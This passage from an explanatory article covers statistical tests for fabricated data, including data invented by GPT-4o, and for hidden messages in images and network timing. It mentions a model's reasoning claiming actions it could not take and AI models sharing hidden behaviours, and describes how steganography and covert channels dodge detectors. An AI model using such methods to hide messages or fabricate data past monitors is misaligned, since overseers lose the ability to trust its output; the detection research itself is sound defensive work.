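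Some innocent sequences fit Benford's law just as closely. The first 96 numbers in the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... include 29 that begin with 1, 17 with 2 and 12 with 3. Their chi-square against Benford's law is 0.27, while random draws from the Benford distribution would average 8. Each number is twice the one before, so the leading digits do not vary as independent draws would.

### Last digits

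The last digit of a precise measurement depends on tiny influences, so all ten digits should occur about equally often. If a scale reads to the nearest 100 grams, nothing about a patient makes 70.4 kg more likely than 70.7 kg. The investigator counts the final digits and uses a chi-square test with nine degrees of freedom to compare the counts with equal frequencies. The figures need not span several powers of ten, so the test works on much of the data that Benford's law excludes.

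Digit tests work against fabricators because people are poor at imitating chance. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication* cites a 1995 experiment in which James Mosimann and colleagues found that most people could not produce random digits when inventing data. The same page is wrong to conclude that numbers are falsified if their digits are not uniform, because a nurse who reads blood pressure from a dial and rounds to the nearest 10 produces honest figures that all end in 0.

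In experiments with leading digits, whether Benford's law detected invented numbers depended on what participants had to invent. Crone and Green report that the law failed in early studies, where participants made up meaningless random figures. Critics objected that real fabricators invent numbers that mean something. In a later experiment, participants made up regression coefficients, which describe how strongly one variable depends on another, and the law detected those. Other researchers have since used it to distinguish data in retracted papers from genuine data in medicine, economics, accounting and biology.

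Investigators can take the reference distribution from genuine data instead of a theoretical law, as with clinical trials. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* did this with genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 fake ones. A machine-learning program that used digit frequencies distinguished real from fake almost perfectly, including fakes built from real samples. But it was trained on labelled examples of the fakes, which an investigator facing an unknown fabricator would not have.

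### Disputes over accounts and elections

In accounting, Benford's law mainly helps investigators decide which records to examine first, because full investigations are expensive. A company's books can deviate from the law for innocent reasons. For example, a firm that sells thousands of subscriptions at $49 has thousands of honest receipts beginning with 4. The usual tests can also disagree about the same accounts. When researchers applied chi-square and MAD tests to companies' reported financial data, the MAD test rejected Benford's law entirely, but the chi-square results did not fully agree. The researchers concluded that the reports deserved some doubt and needed more investigation, and a digit test can support about that much.

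The use of Benford's law to detect election fraud is more disputed. Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, developed a test of the second digit in vote counts. Benford's law predicts that the frequencies of second digits decline more gently than those of first digits, from 12% for 0 to 8.5% for 9. After Iran's 2009 presidential election, Mebane found that the second digits in Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's counts differed significantly from this prediction. Ballot boxes with very few invalid votes had the most influence on the test result, which suggested that someone had stuffed them. In 2011 Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook argued that Benford's law is a misleading indicator of election fraud. Mebane disputed their method but agreed that the test needs many caveats. The test also misses real problems, as it did in Florida in 2000, where known distortions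 affected many votes.

Researchers at Columbia University examined the last two digits of the Iranian counts. Two random digits are neither identical nor adjacent 70% of the time, counting 0 and 9 as adjacent. The Iranian counts had fewer such pairs than expected, and their last digits were uneven. The researchers put the probability of both in a fair election below 0.5%. This evidence points to people inventing totals, but the same tests would not detect ballot stuffing, because officials would still count the added ballots and arrive at totals with ordinary last digits.

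After the 2020 US presidential election, some people claimed fraud because the first digits of Joe Biden's precinct vote totals in Chicago and Milwaukee did not follow Benford's law. The law was not a suitable reference because precincts rarely record more than a few thousand votes or fewer than several dozen. If most precincts cast 400 to 700 votes and a candidate wins about 80% of them, most of that candidate's totals will begin with 3, 4 or 5. Mebane, whose test uses second digits, rejected the first-digit claim.

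### Numbers invented by language models

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent data for a clinical trial of two cornea operations that would support a false conclusion. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, who checked the invented data for the journal *Nature*, found inconsistencies only after a thorough examination.

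*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* lists seven flaws in the same dataset. Two are forms of over-regularity. No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial, and one measure of eyesight took only five different values. The second and third digits of two variables were also unevenly distributed. The rest were ordinary errors, such as first names that did not match the patient's sex, operations at weekends and surprisingly many patients aged exactly 17. The analysis did not use Benford's law, which does not apply to measurements with such a narrow range.

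In a larger test two years later, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) ran 304 checks on 12 datasets that GPT-4o had invented for three fictional eye studies. Of these checks, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. Seven found repetitive patterns in last digits, 12 found mismatched names, and another 12 found weekend visits. The team then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes. In 12 new datasets, only 14 checks (5%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Digit tests can detect data that a model invents without such instructions, but a user who knows the tests can have the model avoid the patterns they detect.

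A model's digit errors may also differ from a person's. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the numbers in a 22-terabyte collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit from 0 to 9 equally often. The models produced too many small digits, and Mistral-7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of the correct 10%. In wrong answers, the first incorrect digit followed Benford's law even more closely. A model that makes up figures might therefore pass a Benford test that a person's invented figures would fail, but fail a last-digit test because it also produces too many small digits in that position. This is conjecture, because Shao and colleagues studied arithmetic mistakes, not fabricated records.

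Other models also favor certain numbers, as GPT-4o favors 42 and 7. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number 75,600 times, using seven languages, three ranges and six settings of temperature, which controls how varied the output is. Across these conditions the models often returned the same few numbers, which Coronado-Blázquez attributes to human habits in the training text. The written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned rolling dice, using the current time and running a computer program, which it had no means of doing. In about 60% of cases it then simply picked a number, often a well-known choice such as 42 or 73.

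The clearest evidence of over-regularity comes from tables of results in invented research papers. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables from about 1,000 genuine papers on language technology with tables from a similar number invented by GPT-4o. On average, the most common value made up 20% of the numbers in an invented table and 11% in a genuine one. Values rose or fell without interruption in 42% of the invented columns and 19% of the genuine ones. Genuine rows were twice as likely as invented rows to contain a number equal to the difference between two others, as happens when researchers report an improvement over an earlier result.

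A detector that combined such features with the layout of the tables and how well another language model could predict their contents caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Layout alone caught 85% and numerical patterns alone 70%, so the detector's success did not depend much on the numbers. The full detector caught only 22% of papers from the later GPT-5.2. When Huang and colleagues ran it on 1,469 papers from a leading conference, it flagged 17. They treat these as candidates for manual review, because unusual formatting or errors in extracting a table can also raise the score.

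Asking a language model for a particular statistical pattern can make its output less natural. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o invented lists of 1,000 cities, websites and companies. Many quantities of this kind, such as city populations, follow a power law, with many small values and a few very large ones. The higher the exponent, the rarer the large values. The exponent for cities was about 1.65, which is plausible, when the prompt asked only for realistic data, but rose to about 3 when the prompt specified a power law. At an exponent of 1.65, about 22% of values are more than ten times the smallest, but at 3 only 1% are, so the second list has too little spread to follow Benford's law.

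### Test scores and answer letters

Benford's law does not apply directly to most AI evaluation results. A model that scores between 60% and 95% on a set of tests will have leading digits from 6 to 9, whether it is honest or not. Because scores have a fixed maximum, an evaluator who wanted to use the law would first have to derive a quantity from them that spans several powers of ten. Numerical answers to physics problems can span that range, but the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test are labels with no leading digit.

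Chi-square and entropy tests still work on answer letters if the investigator has a suitable reference distribution. That distribution has to be based on the answer key and on how comparable models respond when they are trying to do well. A uniform distribution is a poor substitute because the correct answers may not be evenly spread across the letters.

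## Fabricated records close to the average

A medical record contains many measurements of one person, so investigators can test both the digits in each value and how the values fit together. One sign of fabrication is a patient whose measurements are nearly all close to average. Analysts discuss these "too good to be true" patients less often than patients with extreme values, according to *Understanding the influence of individual variables contributing to multivariate outliers*.

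### Distance from the average patient

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, between a patient's record and the average record. It allows for how much each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements are related:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the patient's values, μ is the list of averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each measurement and how each pair varies together. With only two measurements, one can convert each to a z-score and use their correlation r:

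D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Outlying Correlation Coefficients in Multicenter Clinical Trials*, use data on 65 students with an average height of 159.5 cm (standard deviation 7.2) and an average weight of 54.5 kg (standard deviation 9.2). The correlation between height and weight is 0.43. Three imaginary students from this group would have the following distances:

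| Student | Height | Weight | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and heavy | 166.7 cm | 63.7 kg | 1.40 |
| Tall and light | 166.7 cm | 45.3 kg | 3.51 |
| Near both averages | 160 cm | 55 kg | 0.006 |

Both tall students are exactly one standard deviation from average on each measurement. The light one is further from the centre because tall students tend to be heavier.

If the measurements follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. Researchers normally use the upper tail. *Accelerating functional gene discovery in osteoarthritis*, for example, treats the most distant 2.5% as outliers. Inlier detection uses the lower tail instead. About one honest student in 360 would be as close to the centre as the third student in the table, so one such record proves little.

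The test becomes more powerful with more measurements. With ten measurements per patient, the average D² is 10, and only about one in 5,800 patients with genuine records has a value below 1. A large trial will include a few such patients by chance. But if all the records are genuine, the probability that 3 of the 40 patients at one hospital are that close to the centre is about 1 in 20 million.

Some clinical trial software includes this check. JMP's *Multivariate Inliers and Outliers* plots distances on a logarithmic scale so that very small ones are easy to see. Some trial monitors use the same distance only to find outliers. For example, *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* looked for hospitals more than two standard deviations from the average.

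Little direct evidence shows how well inlier detection works on real fraud. The two faked patients identified in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* were test cases that the program's developers had placed close to the mean. The program missed several other faked patients, either because their data did not fit its assumptions or because there were too few of them at one hospital.

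### Inventing one measurement at a time

A more careful fabricator might invent heights and weights separately, giving each column the right average and spread. Each column would look genuine, but the tall patients would be no heavier on average than the short ones. The average D² would then be 2/(1 − r²) instead of 2. For the students' heights and weights this is 2.45, a difference that is hard to notice. For two measurements with a correlation of 0.9, it is 10.5, and many of the invented patients would be outliers.

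These mistakes can also cancel out. If the fabricator ignores a correlation of 0.9 but uses only 44% of the true spread, the average D² is almost exactly 2. Monitors therefore need to check spread and correlation separately. A fabricator who instead calculates each weight from the height by a fixed rule produces a correlation too close to 1.

Even people with medical training find correlations hard to imitate. In an earlier experiment, 34 medical faculty members who had detailed instructions and knew the original data each invented heights and weights for 40 patients. Desmet and colleagues placed each invented set among 19 simulated honest hospitals and tested for unusual correlations, repeating this 100 times. They detected half of the invented sets more than 90% of the time and two-thirds more than 50% of the time. Sets whose correlation happened to be close to the real one were the hardest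 to detect.

The same tests flagged hospitals in real trials where nobody suspected fraud. At one, 13 of 22 patients had a recorded blood pressure of exactly 120/80. At another, the five patients' readings were multiples of 10 and fell on three points in a straight line. Rounding can produce this regularity in a small group. A hospital whose patients come from a homogeneous population may also have an unusually small spread and a weak correlation.

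### A suspect trial and a confirmed fraud

*Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues, 2005) examined a trial of a fruit and vegetable diet for 831 heart patients. Referees for the medical journal *BMJ* had doubted the trial's data. The study compared them with data on 838 patients from a drug trial that nobody had questioned.

The main evidence was ordinary deviation from what chance would produce. Before treatment began, the diet trial's two supposedly random groups differed significantly in variance on 16 of 22 measurements and in average on 10, where chance would account for about one of each. Average height was almost the same in both groups, but the standard deviation of height was 6.9 cm in one and 3.9 cm in the other. In the drug trial, none of the five available measurements differed significantly between the groups.

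Cholesterol also seemed to vary too little in the diet trial, where its standard deviation was about 0.3 mmol/l, compared with 1.2 in the drug trial. The two trials recruited different kinds of patients, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the two halves of the diet trial, which should have differed only by chance.

Al-Marzouki and colleagues considered two innocent or partly innocent explanations. If doctors had interfered with the random assignment, the averages should have differed most for things they could easily see, such as weight, and the variances should have differed little. Having different staff record each group could explain the different patterns in the last digits, but not the differences in averages and variances. The team concluded that someone had fabricated or falsified the data. An editorial in the same issue, *Investigating allegations of scientific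 misconduct*, described the doubts about the researcher's work as unresolved, so the fraud is strongly suspected but not confirmed.

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995, had a confirmed case of fraud. One centre reported 438 patients who never received the trial drugs as the protocol required, and a court later convicted the investigator responsible. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues gave the database to an analyst who did not know which centre was fraudulent or what had happened there (*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, 2021).

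In this approach, called central statistical monitoring, a coordinating office compares each centre's data with the data from all the others. The software ran 838 tests per centre and combined the results into one p-value, adjusting for related tests and for natural differences between centres. Five centres had a p-value below 0.05. The fraudulent centre ranked second, with a p-value of 0.00007.

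The centre's data were too regular in some respects and deviant in others. Pulse, blood pressure and many laboratory results varied very little between patients and from one visit to the next. Blood tests later found that every sample from the centre was a mixture of blood from a few people, which may explain the laboratory results. The ordinary deviations included many missing values and no reports of minor side effects. The combined score does not show how much each kind of evidence contributed, so the case does not prove that over-regularity alone would have exposed the fraud.

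The highest-ranking centre was innocent. Its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere, which explained all its discrepancies. The other three had p-values of about 0.03, and chance alone would put about three of 60 honest centres below 0.05. A low score was therefore a reason to investigate a centre, but the investigators still needed blood tests to confirm the fraud.

The analysis could have flagged the fraudulent centre sooner. When de Viron and colleagues repeated it on earlier versions of the database, the centre first stood out in May 1991, when a quarter of its data was available. The trial's own staff began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the database had already been cleaned of errors that would have made the centre harder to spot during the trial.

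### Detection rates in simulated trials

A monitoring method's sensitivity is the share of bad centres it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest centres it does not flag. In *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023) measured both in simulated trials with ten centres of 50 patients each. In one centre, they raised the average of a single measurement by a fixed percentage.

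| Method | Sensitivity, 10% shift | 20% shift | 30% shift | 40% shift | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 69% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 45% at most |
| Hatayama | 61% | 73% | 87% | 97% | 45% at most |
| Distance | 24% | 52% | 83% | 97% | over 90% |
| Desmet | 7% | 26% | 54% | 81% | over 90% |

The t-test finds most bad centres but would also flag about five of the nine honest ones in every trial, partly because it treats any real difference between centres as suspicious, although hospitals naturally serve different populations. The Desmet method allows for such differences but, as a result, misses most small shifts.

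These figures apply only to ordinary deviations. The Distance method, for instance, divides a centre's average squared deviation from the overall mean by the variance of the whole trial, and flags the centre if the ratio is too large. A centre whose records were all invented to be close to the average would have a ratio near zero and would not be flagged. Monitors could catch it by also flagging ratios that are too small, but Niangoran and colleagues did not test this.

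### Madoff's steady returns

Values reported over time can also vary too little. The best-known example is Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays investors with their own money or that of later investors. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large American companies, along with options contracts that protected against large losses but gave up some of the gains in a rising market.

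Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, compared the returns of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested through Madoff, with a simulation of the strategy Madoff claimed to use, based on real market data from the same 215 months.

| | Average annual return | Annual volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 share index | 9.64% | 14.28% |

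Madoff's average return was plausible, since the simulated strategy earned slightly more. (With more realistic option prices, it earned about five percentage points less.) But the volatility, or standard deviation of the returns, was suspiciously low. A lower-tail chi-square test multiplies the 214 degrees of freedom by the ratio of the reported variance to the expected one. The result is about 11, compared with an average of 214 if the returns had the expected variance. If monthly returns are roughly normal and independent, the probability of a result this low is practically zero.

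The share of losing months was also too low. According to Sherwood News, 198 of the 215 reported months were positive, so at most 8% were losses, and the worst was a loss of 0.64%. Normally distributed returns with the simulated strategy's average and volatility would be negative in about 38% of months, or roughly 80 of the 215.

Before the collapse, sceptics interviewed for Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* questioned the consistency of Madoff's returns more than their size. In March 2001 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned the SEC, the US securities regulator, that Madoff had reported 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. In August 1998, when the market fell 14.6%, Madoff reported a gain of 0.3%. Markopolos also calculated that there were not enough options on the exchange for Madoff to be doing what he claimed. This calculation did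 not depend on the returns, so it strengthened the case considerably.

Smooth returns often have innocent causes. A savings account never has a losing month, and a property fund can look steady because appraisers seldom revalue its buildings. Neither explanation fits Madoff, who reported returns well above savings rates and claimed to own shares that traded every day. Options can also make returns very smooth, but Bernard and Boyle cite another study in which this left so little return that Madoff would have needed to earn an extra 8.5% a year by choosing better shares to match his reported returns.

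Markopolos allowed that Madoff might have had exceptional skill or luck, or real profits from an undisclosed source. One candidate was Madoff's brokerage business, which could see customers' orders before carrying them out. Markopolos estimated that this knowledge was worth only a few cents per share. The low volatility was strong evidence that Madoff was not using the strategy he advertised, but it could not by itself distinguish a Ponzi scheme from a secret way of making real profits.

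### COVID-19 deaths that hardly changed

Probability theory sets a minimum on the expected variation in daily death counts. If deaths occur independently and each person's risk on a given day is small, the daily total follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If deaths average 800 a day, the variance should be about 800 and the standard deviation about 28. Real counts usually vary more, because infections come in clusters and offices report fewer deaths at weekends. A variance well below the mean is therefore hard to explain by chance.

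In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) applied this test to figures collected by the World Health Organization. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths. The mean is 794.7 and the variance is 10.6. Only 7 of a million simulated Poisson weeks had a variance that small. The chi-square formula for dice, with the mean as the expected count for each day, gives a statistic of 0.08, while the average statistic for seven Poisson counts is 6. In the same week, the United States reported between 1,185 and 2,010 deaths a day, with a variance about 80 times the mean.

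Kobak then tested 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. Since 5% of weeks with honest data could fail by chance, he flagged a country only if at least 15 weeks failed, or four in a row. Chance alone would flag fewer than one country in a thousand. He flagged seventeen countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. Roukema (2021), in *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts*, had already pointed out some of them. Nicaragua reported exactly one death a week from the beginning of 2021. In Russia, 82 of 85 regions failed the test, compared with none of 60 American jurisdictions.

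Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level, provides an independent check. Eight of the ten countries with the largest gaps between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths had failed the test. But Mongolia failed even though its excess deaths were below its reported COVID-19 deaths, and Kobak notes that many countries with poor records undercount deaths without any underdispersion.

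A country that can process only a fixed number of tests may honestly report the same number of cases every day. Kobak considers this unlikely here, because most of the underdispersion was in deaths, which were far fewer than cases, and it often appeared when a country was reporting lower numbers than it had before. Officials may also have spread a backlog evenly over several days, which would make the daily figures artificial but leave the total correct. Kobak thinks the most likely explanation is deliberate tampering, though not necessarily with malicious intent. The excess deaths make concealment probable, since low variance shows only that someone or something smoothed the figures.

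### Finding honest sources for comparison

The stroke trial had 59 other centres following the same protocol, and Kobak had more than 200 other countries and territories as well as a theoretical minimum for the variance. Evaluators of AI systems often have neither a comparable group nor a theoretical minimum. The leading models are few and differ in size, training and instructions, and evaluators cannot be sure that any of them is honest. Running one model thousands of times shows precisely how that model behaves, but not what is normal for other models.

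The comparison sources must also be independent of the suspect. De Viron and colleagues recommend at least five centres, and warn that monitoring may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data. In Madoff's case, according to Euromoney, the risk-management firm Riskdata found that most hedge funds with a similar risk profile were managed by him or connected to him, so their similar returns were no evidence that his were normal. AI models from one developer, or models trained on one another's output, could likewise share a hidden behaviour, so each would look normal compared with the others.

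## Hidden messages in images and network traffic

Some ways of hiding a message alter an image or a stream of network traffic so predictably that an analyst can test for the alteration itself, without needing unaltered examples for comparison.

### Overwriting the lowest bits

A greyscale photograph stores each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, or bits. The lowest bit determines whether the number is even or odd. Changing it turns 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, a difference too small to see. The simplest steganography programs overwrite these lowest bits with a message, one bit per pixel. Senders usually encrypt the message first, so its bits look like coin tosses.

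Suppose 180 pixels have the value 100 and 60 have the value 101. Overwriting their lowest bits at random switches about half of each group to the other value, so each value ends up with about 90 + 30 = 120 pixels. The same levelling happens to 102 and 103, and to every other pair of values that differ only in the lowest bit.

Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, based their chi-square attack on this effect. The analyst does not need the original image, because overwriting moves pixels only within a pair. The pair's total is 240 both before and after, so half the total in the suspect image gives the expected count of 120. For each pair, the attack enters the count of one value and its expected count in the chi-square formula. The number of degrees of freedom is one less than the number of pairs. Here is the calculation for five invented pairs, using the even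 value of each:

| Pair of values | Clean image | Full message | Expected count | Contribution, clean | Contribution, full message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 180, 60 | 126, 114 | 120 | 30.0 | 0.30 |
| 102 and 103 | 70, 110 | 85, 95 | 90 | 4.4 | 0.28 |
| 104 and 105 | 200, 140 | 177, 163 | 170 | 5.3 | 0.29 |
| 106 and 107 | 45, 75 | 57, 63 | 60 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 108 and 109 | 130, 90 | 116, 104 | 110 | 3.6 | 0.33 |
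| Total | | | | 47.1 | 1.34 |

With four degrees of freedom, the clean image has a p-value of about 1 in 700 million and the image with the message has one of 0.85. A high p-value is evidence of a hidden message here, because the test assumes that a message is present and measures how badly the image fits what the hider's method would produce. Fisher, by contrast, compared Mendel's counts with what honest experiments would produce.

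The p-value for a full message is usually close to 1 because the formula counts only one value from each pair. If a pair covers 240 pixels, that count varies like the number of heads in 240 coin tosses, which has a mean of 120 and a variance of 60. The formula divides the squared deviation by the mean, so each pair adds about 0.5 to the total on average. A greyscale image has 128 pairs, so a full message gives a total of about 64, while a true chi-square statistic with 127 degrees of freedom would average 127.

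### Short and scattered messages

Westfeld and Pfitzmann tried the attack on a picture of floor tiles with a message in its upper half. They calculated the p-value for a growing sample of pixels, starting at the top. It was 0.88 for the first 1% of the pixels and 0.98 for the first 2%. When the sample reached 52%, it included enough unaltered pixels to lower the p-value to essentially 0. The drop showed roughly where the message ended.

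The attack failed when a message filling half the capacity was scattered over the whole image. A formula in lecture slides by Pak (2013) shows why. If the message overwrites a fraction q of the lowest bits, the expected count of a value that started with a pixels, and whose partner started with b, is

(1 − q/2)·a + (q/2)·b

With q at one half, the counts of 180 and 60 become about 150 and 90. Every pair is now halfway to level, but the test checks for pairs that are fully level. In the five-pair example, the total would be about 11.8 and the p-value about 0.02. With all 128 pairs, the p-value would normally be practically 0, as for a clean image. Recognising 150 and 90 as suspicious would require knowing that the counts were originally 180 and 60.

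Scattering does not always defeat the attack. Böhme and Westfeld (2004), in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, scattered messages over 100 small greyscale photographs. The attack detected 78 of the 100 when the messages averaged 0.77 bits per pixel, and 35 when they averaged 0.20. It also flagged 8 of the 100 clean photographs. The images were only 284 by 213 pixels, which probably contributed to both the detections and the false alarms, because an uneven pair is harder to distinguish from a level one when it contains few pixels. A refined version of the attack in Westfeld's *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* combined the values into different categories and could detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images, which can hold three.

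False alarms matter most when hidden messages are rare. In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) analysed two million images from eBay auctions. A test that wrongly flags 8% of clean images would have flagged about 160,000 of them. Provos and Honeyman therefore tried to confirm their suspicions by using a network of computers to test passwords from a dictionary. They found no hidden messages. This is good evidence that such messages were rare on eBay, though the search could have missed messages protected by strong passwords.

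### Hiding schemes that preserve the counts

The obvious countermeasure is to keep the pair counts unchanged. A scheme by the computer scientist Elke Franz did this by adding bits to the message until its ratio of 0s to 1s matched the image's. For a pair with counts of 180 and 60, it would embed three 0s for every 1. The counts would stay the same, but the 240 pixels would hold only about 120 bits of the message. The scheme also avoided shades in which a pixel's lowest bit depended on its neighbours' lowest bits, which ruled out 30% of the pixels in an average image.

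Böhme and Westfeld found that the chi-square attack was useless against this scheme, flagging 8 of 100 images with a message and the same number without one. They then designed a test based on neighbouring pixels. Because brightness usually changes gradually, a pixel with the value 99 is more likely to be next to a 100 than a 101, after allowing for how common each value is. Franz's scheme in effect shuffled the 100s and 101s among their positions, which removed this preference. The new test flagged an image if the preference was detectable in at most eight of the pairs of values that the scheme could have used. It flagged all 100 images with full-length messages and 6 of the 100 clean ones.

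For comparison, Böhme and Westfeld hid the same amount of data by simple overwriting and applied the chi-square attack:

| Share of Franz's capacity used | Simple overwriting, detected by chi-square | Franz's scheme, detected by the neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 75% | 62 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| 50% | 45 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| 25% | 35 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

A sender would have been safer using the cruder method for a long message, but Franz's scheme was harder to detect when the message was short, at least by these two tests.

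The scheme preserved the statistics it had used to choose which shades would contain the message, so that the recipient could identify those shades. Böhme and Westfeld could therefore use the same statistics to find the shades and test only them. They concluded that preserving a statistic exactly may be less useful than avoiding unusual patterns, because many statistics vary so much between photographs that an analyst cannot detect a moderate change. They also considered a stricter scheme that would use only pixels whose neighbours all belonged to the same pair. This would defeat the neighbour test, but it left only 15 usable pixels in their example photograph.

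Jsteg, a program released in 1993, hides messages in JPEG images by overwriting the lowest bits of the numbers that encode the image. This evens out the frequencies of values that differ only in their lowest bit, which the chi-square attack detects reliably. A later program, F5, avoids this by moving some of the numbers closer to zero instead. According to Lee et al., all of Jsteg's successors are immune to the chi-square attack, but tests that combine hundreds of statistics, including relationships between neighbouring values, can detect them. Simple overwriting is still hard to detect if the message is very short and scattered over the whole image.

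### Messages in the timing of packets

Computers send data over a network in packets. A covert timing channel encodes a message in the delays between packets, so inspecting the packets' contents won't reveal the message. Malware on a computer inside a secure network could use such a channel to leak a password.

In *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004), Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built a channel in which the sender and receiver divide time into short intervals, where a packet means 1 and no packet means 0. With 40-millisecond intervals, the message 1001101 produces delays of 120, 40 and 80 milliseconds between packets. In a test between two American universities with 60-millisecond intervals, the channel was about 98% accurate and carried just under two characters per second.

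Delays in ordinary traffic vary a lot at some times and little at others, as users click, read and download. The channel uses the same code throughout, so its delays vary by a similar amount from start to finish. Cabuk and colleagues split 2,000 packets into windows of 100 or 250 and calculated the standard deviation σ of the delays in each window. They then compared every window with each later one:

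regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ, for all i < j

A low score is suspicious. For example, four windows of covert traffic might have standard deviations of 56, 58, 55 and 57 milliseconds. The relative differences between them range from 0.02 to 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.01. Four windows of ordinary traffic might have standard deviations of 20, 300, 45 and 900 milliseconds. Their relative differences range from 0.85 to 44, which gives a score of about 17.

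In real traffic, with windows of 100 packets, average scores ranged from 16 for file transfers to 34 for web browsing, compared with 4.6 for the covert channel. One file transfer scored about as low as the channel, because computers send large files at a steady pace. Cabuk and colleagues reported that the test still detected every simple channel without a false alarm. But they had only ten new samples each of web traffic and file transfers, and zero false alarms in 20 samples is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 14%.

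The test failed when the sender switched between intervals of 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds, unless the switches were so frequent that each window contained all three. It also failed when the sender mixed in blocks of ordinary traffic. A second test by Cabuk and colleagues sorted the delays by length and counted how many were almost identical to the next. About 40% of the channel's delays differed from the next by less than 0.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in ordinary traffic. Switching intervals barely changed this, but when half the packets came from ordinary traffic, the test missed at least 87% of the channels. Mixing in that much ordinary traffic also halved the rate at which the sender could transmit the message.

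### Too predictable or too random

Traffic can have the right mix of delays but the wrong order. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, measured order with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a delay when the preceding ones are known:

CE(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

H is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, calculated over all patterns of a given length. Suppose half of all delays are short and half are long, in three different orders:

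| Order of delays | Entropy of single delays | Entropy of pairs | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long alternate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each delay has an 80% chance of being like the last | 1 | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| Random order | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary traffic resembles the middle row because packets tend to arrive in bursts. A sequence of delays that is too predictable or too random can therefore reveal a covert channel, even if each delay occurs as often as it does in ordinary traffic.

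In practice, conditional entropy needs a correction. Most long patterns occur only once in a limited sample, so the next delay appears perfectly predictable even when the order is random. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used corrected conditional entropy:

CCE = CE(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) + perc(Xₘ) · EN(X₁)

Here perc(Xₘ) is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once, and EN(X₁) is the entropy of single delays. If every pattern is unique, CE is 0 and the correction adds the full entropy of single delays, which is the correct value for delays in random order. The test calculates CCE for increasing pattern lengths and uses the lowest value.

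The number of categories also matters. For CCE, Gianvecchio and Wang sorted delays into five categories, each containing a fifth of ordinary delays, so that patterns would recur often enough to count. They used 65,536 categories for a separate test, which measures the entropy of single delays and can detect very small changes in how common each delay is.

### Detection rates for four channels

In *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang tested these measures on four channels. The first was Cabuk's on-off channel, which switched between three intervals every 100 packets. A replay channel split recorded delays from real traffic into a shorter and a longer group, then replayed a random delay from one group to send a 0 and from the other to send a 1. A model-based channel generated delays from a distribution fitted to real traffic and refitted it every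 100 packets. JitterBug, a device hidden in a keyboard, delayed keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds to leak what someone typed during a remote login session.

The comparison used 100 samples of 2,000 delays for each kind of traffic, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary samples. It included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

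| Test | On-off | Replay | Model-based | JitterBug | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0–2% |
| Regularity | 54% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1–3% |
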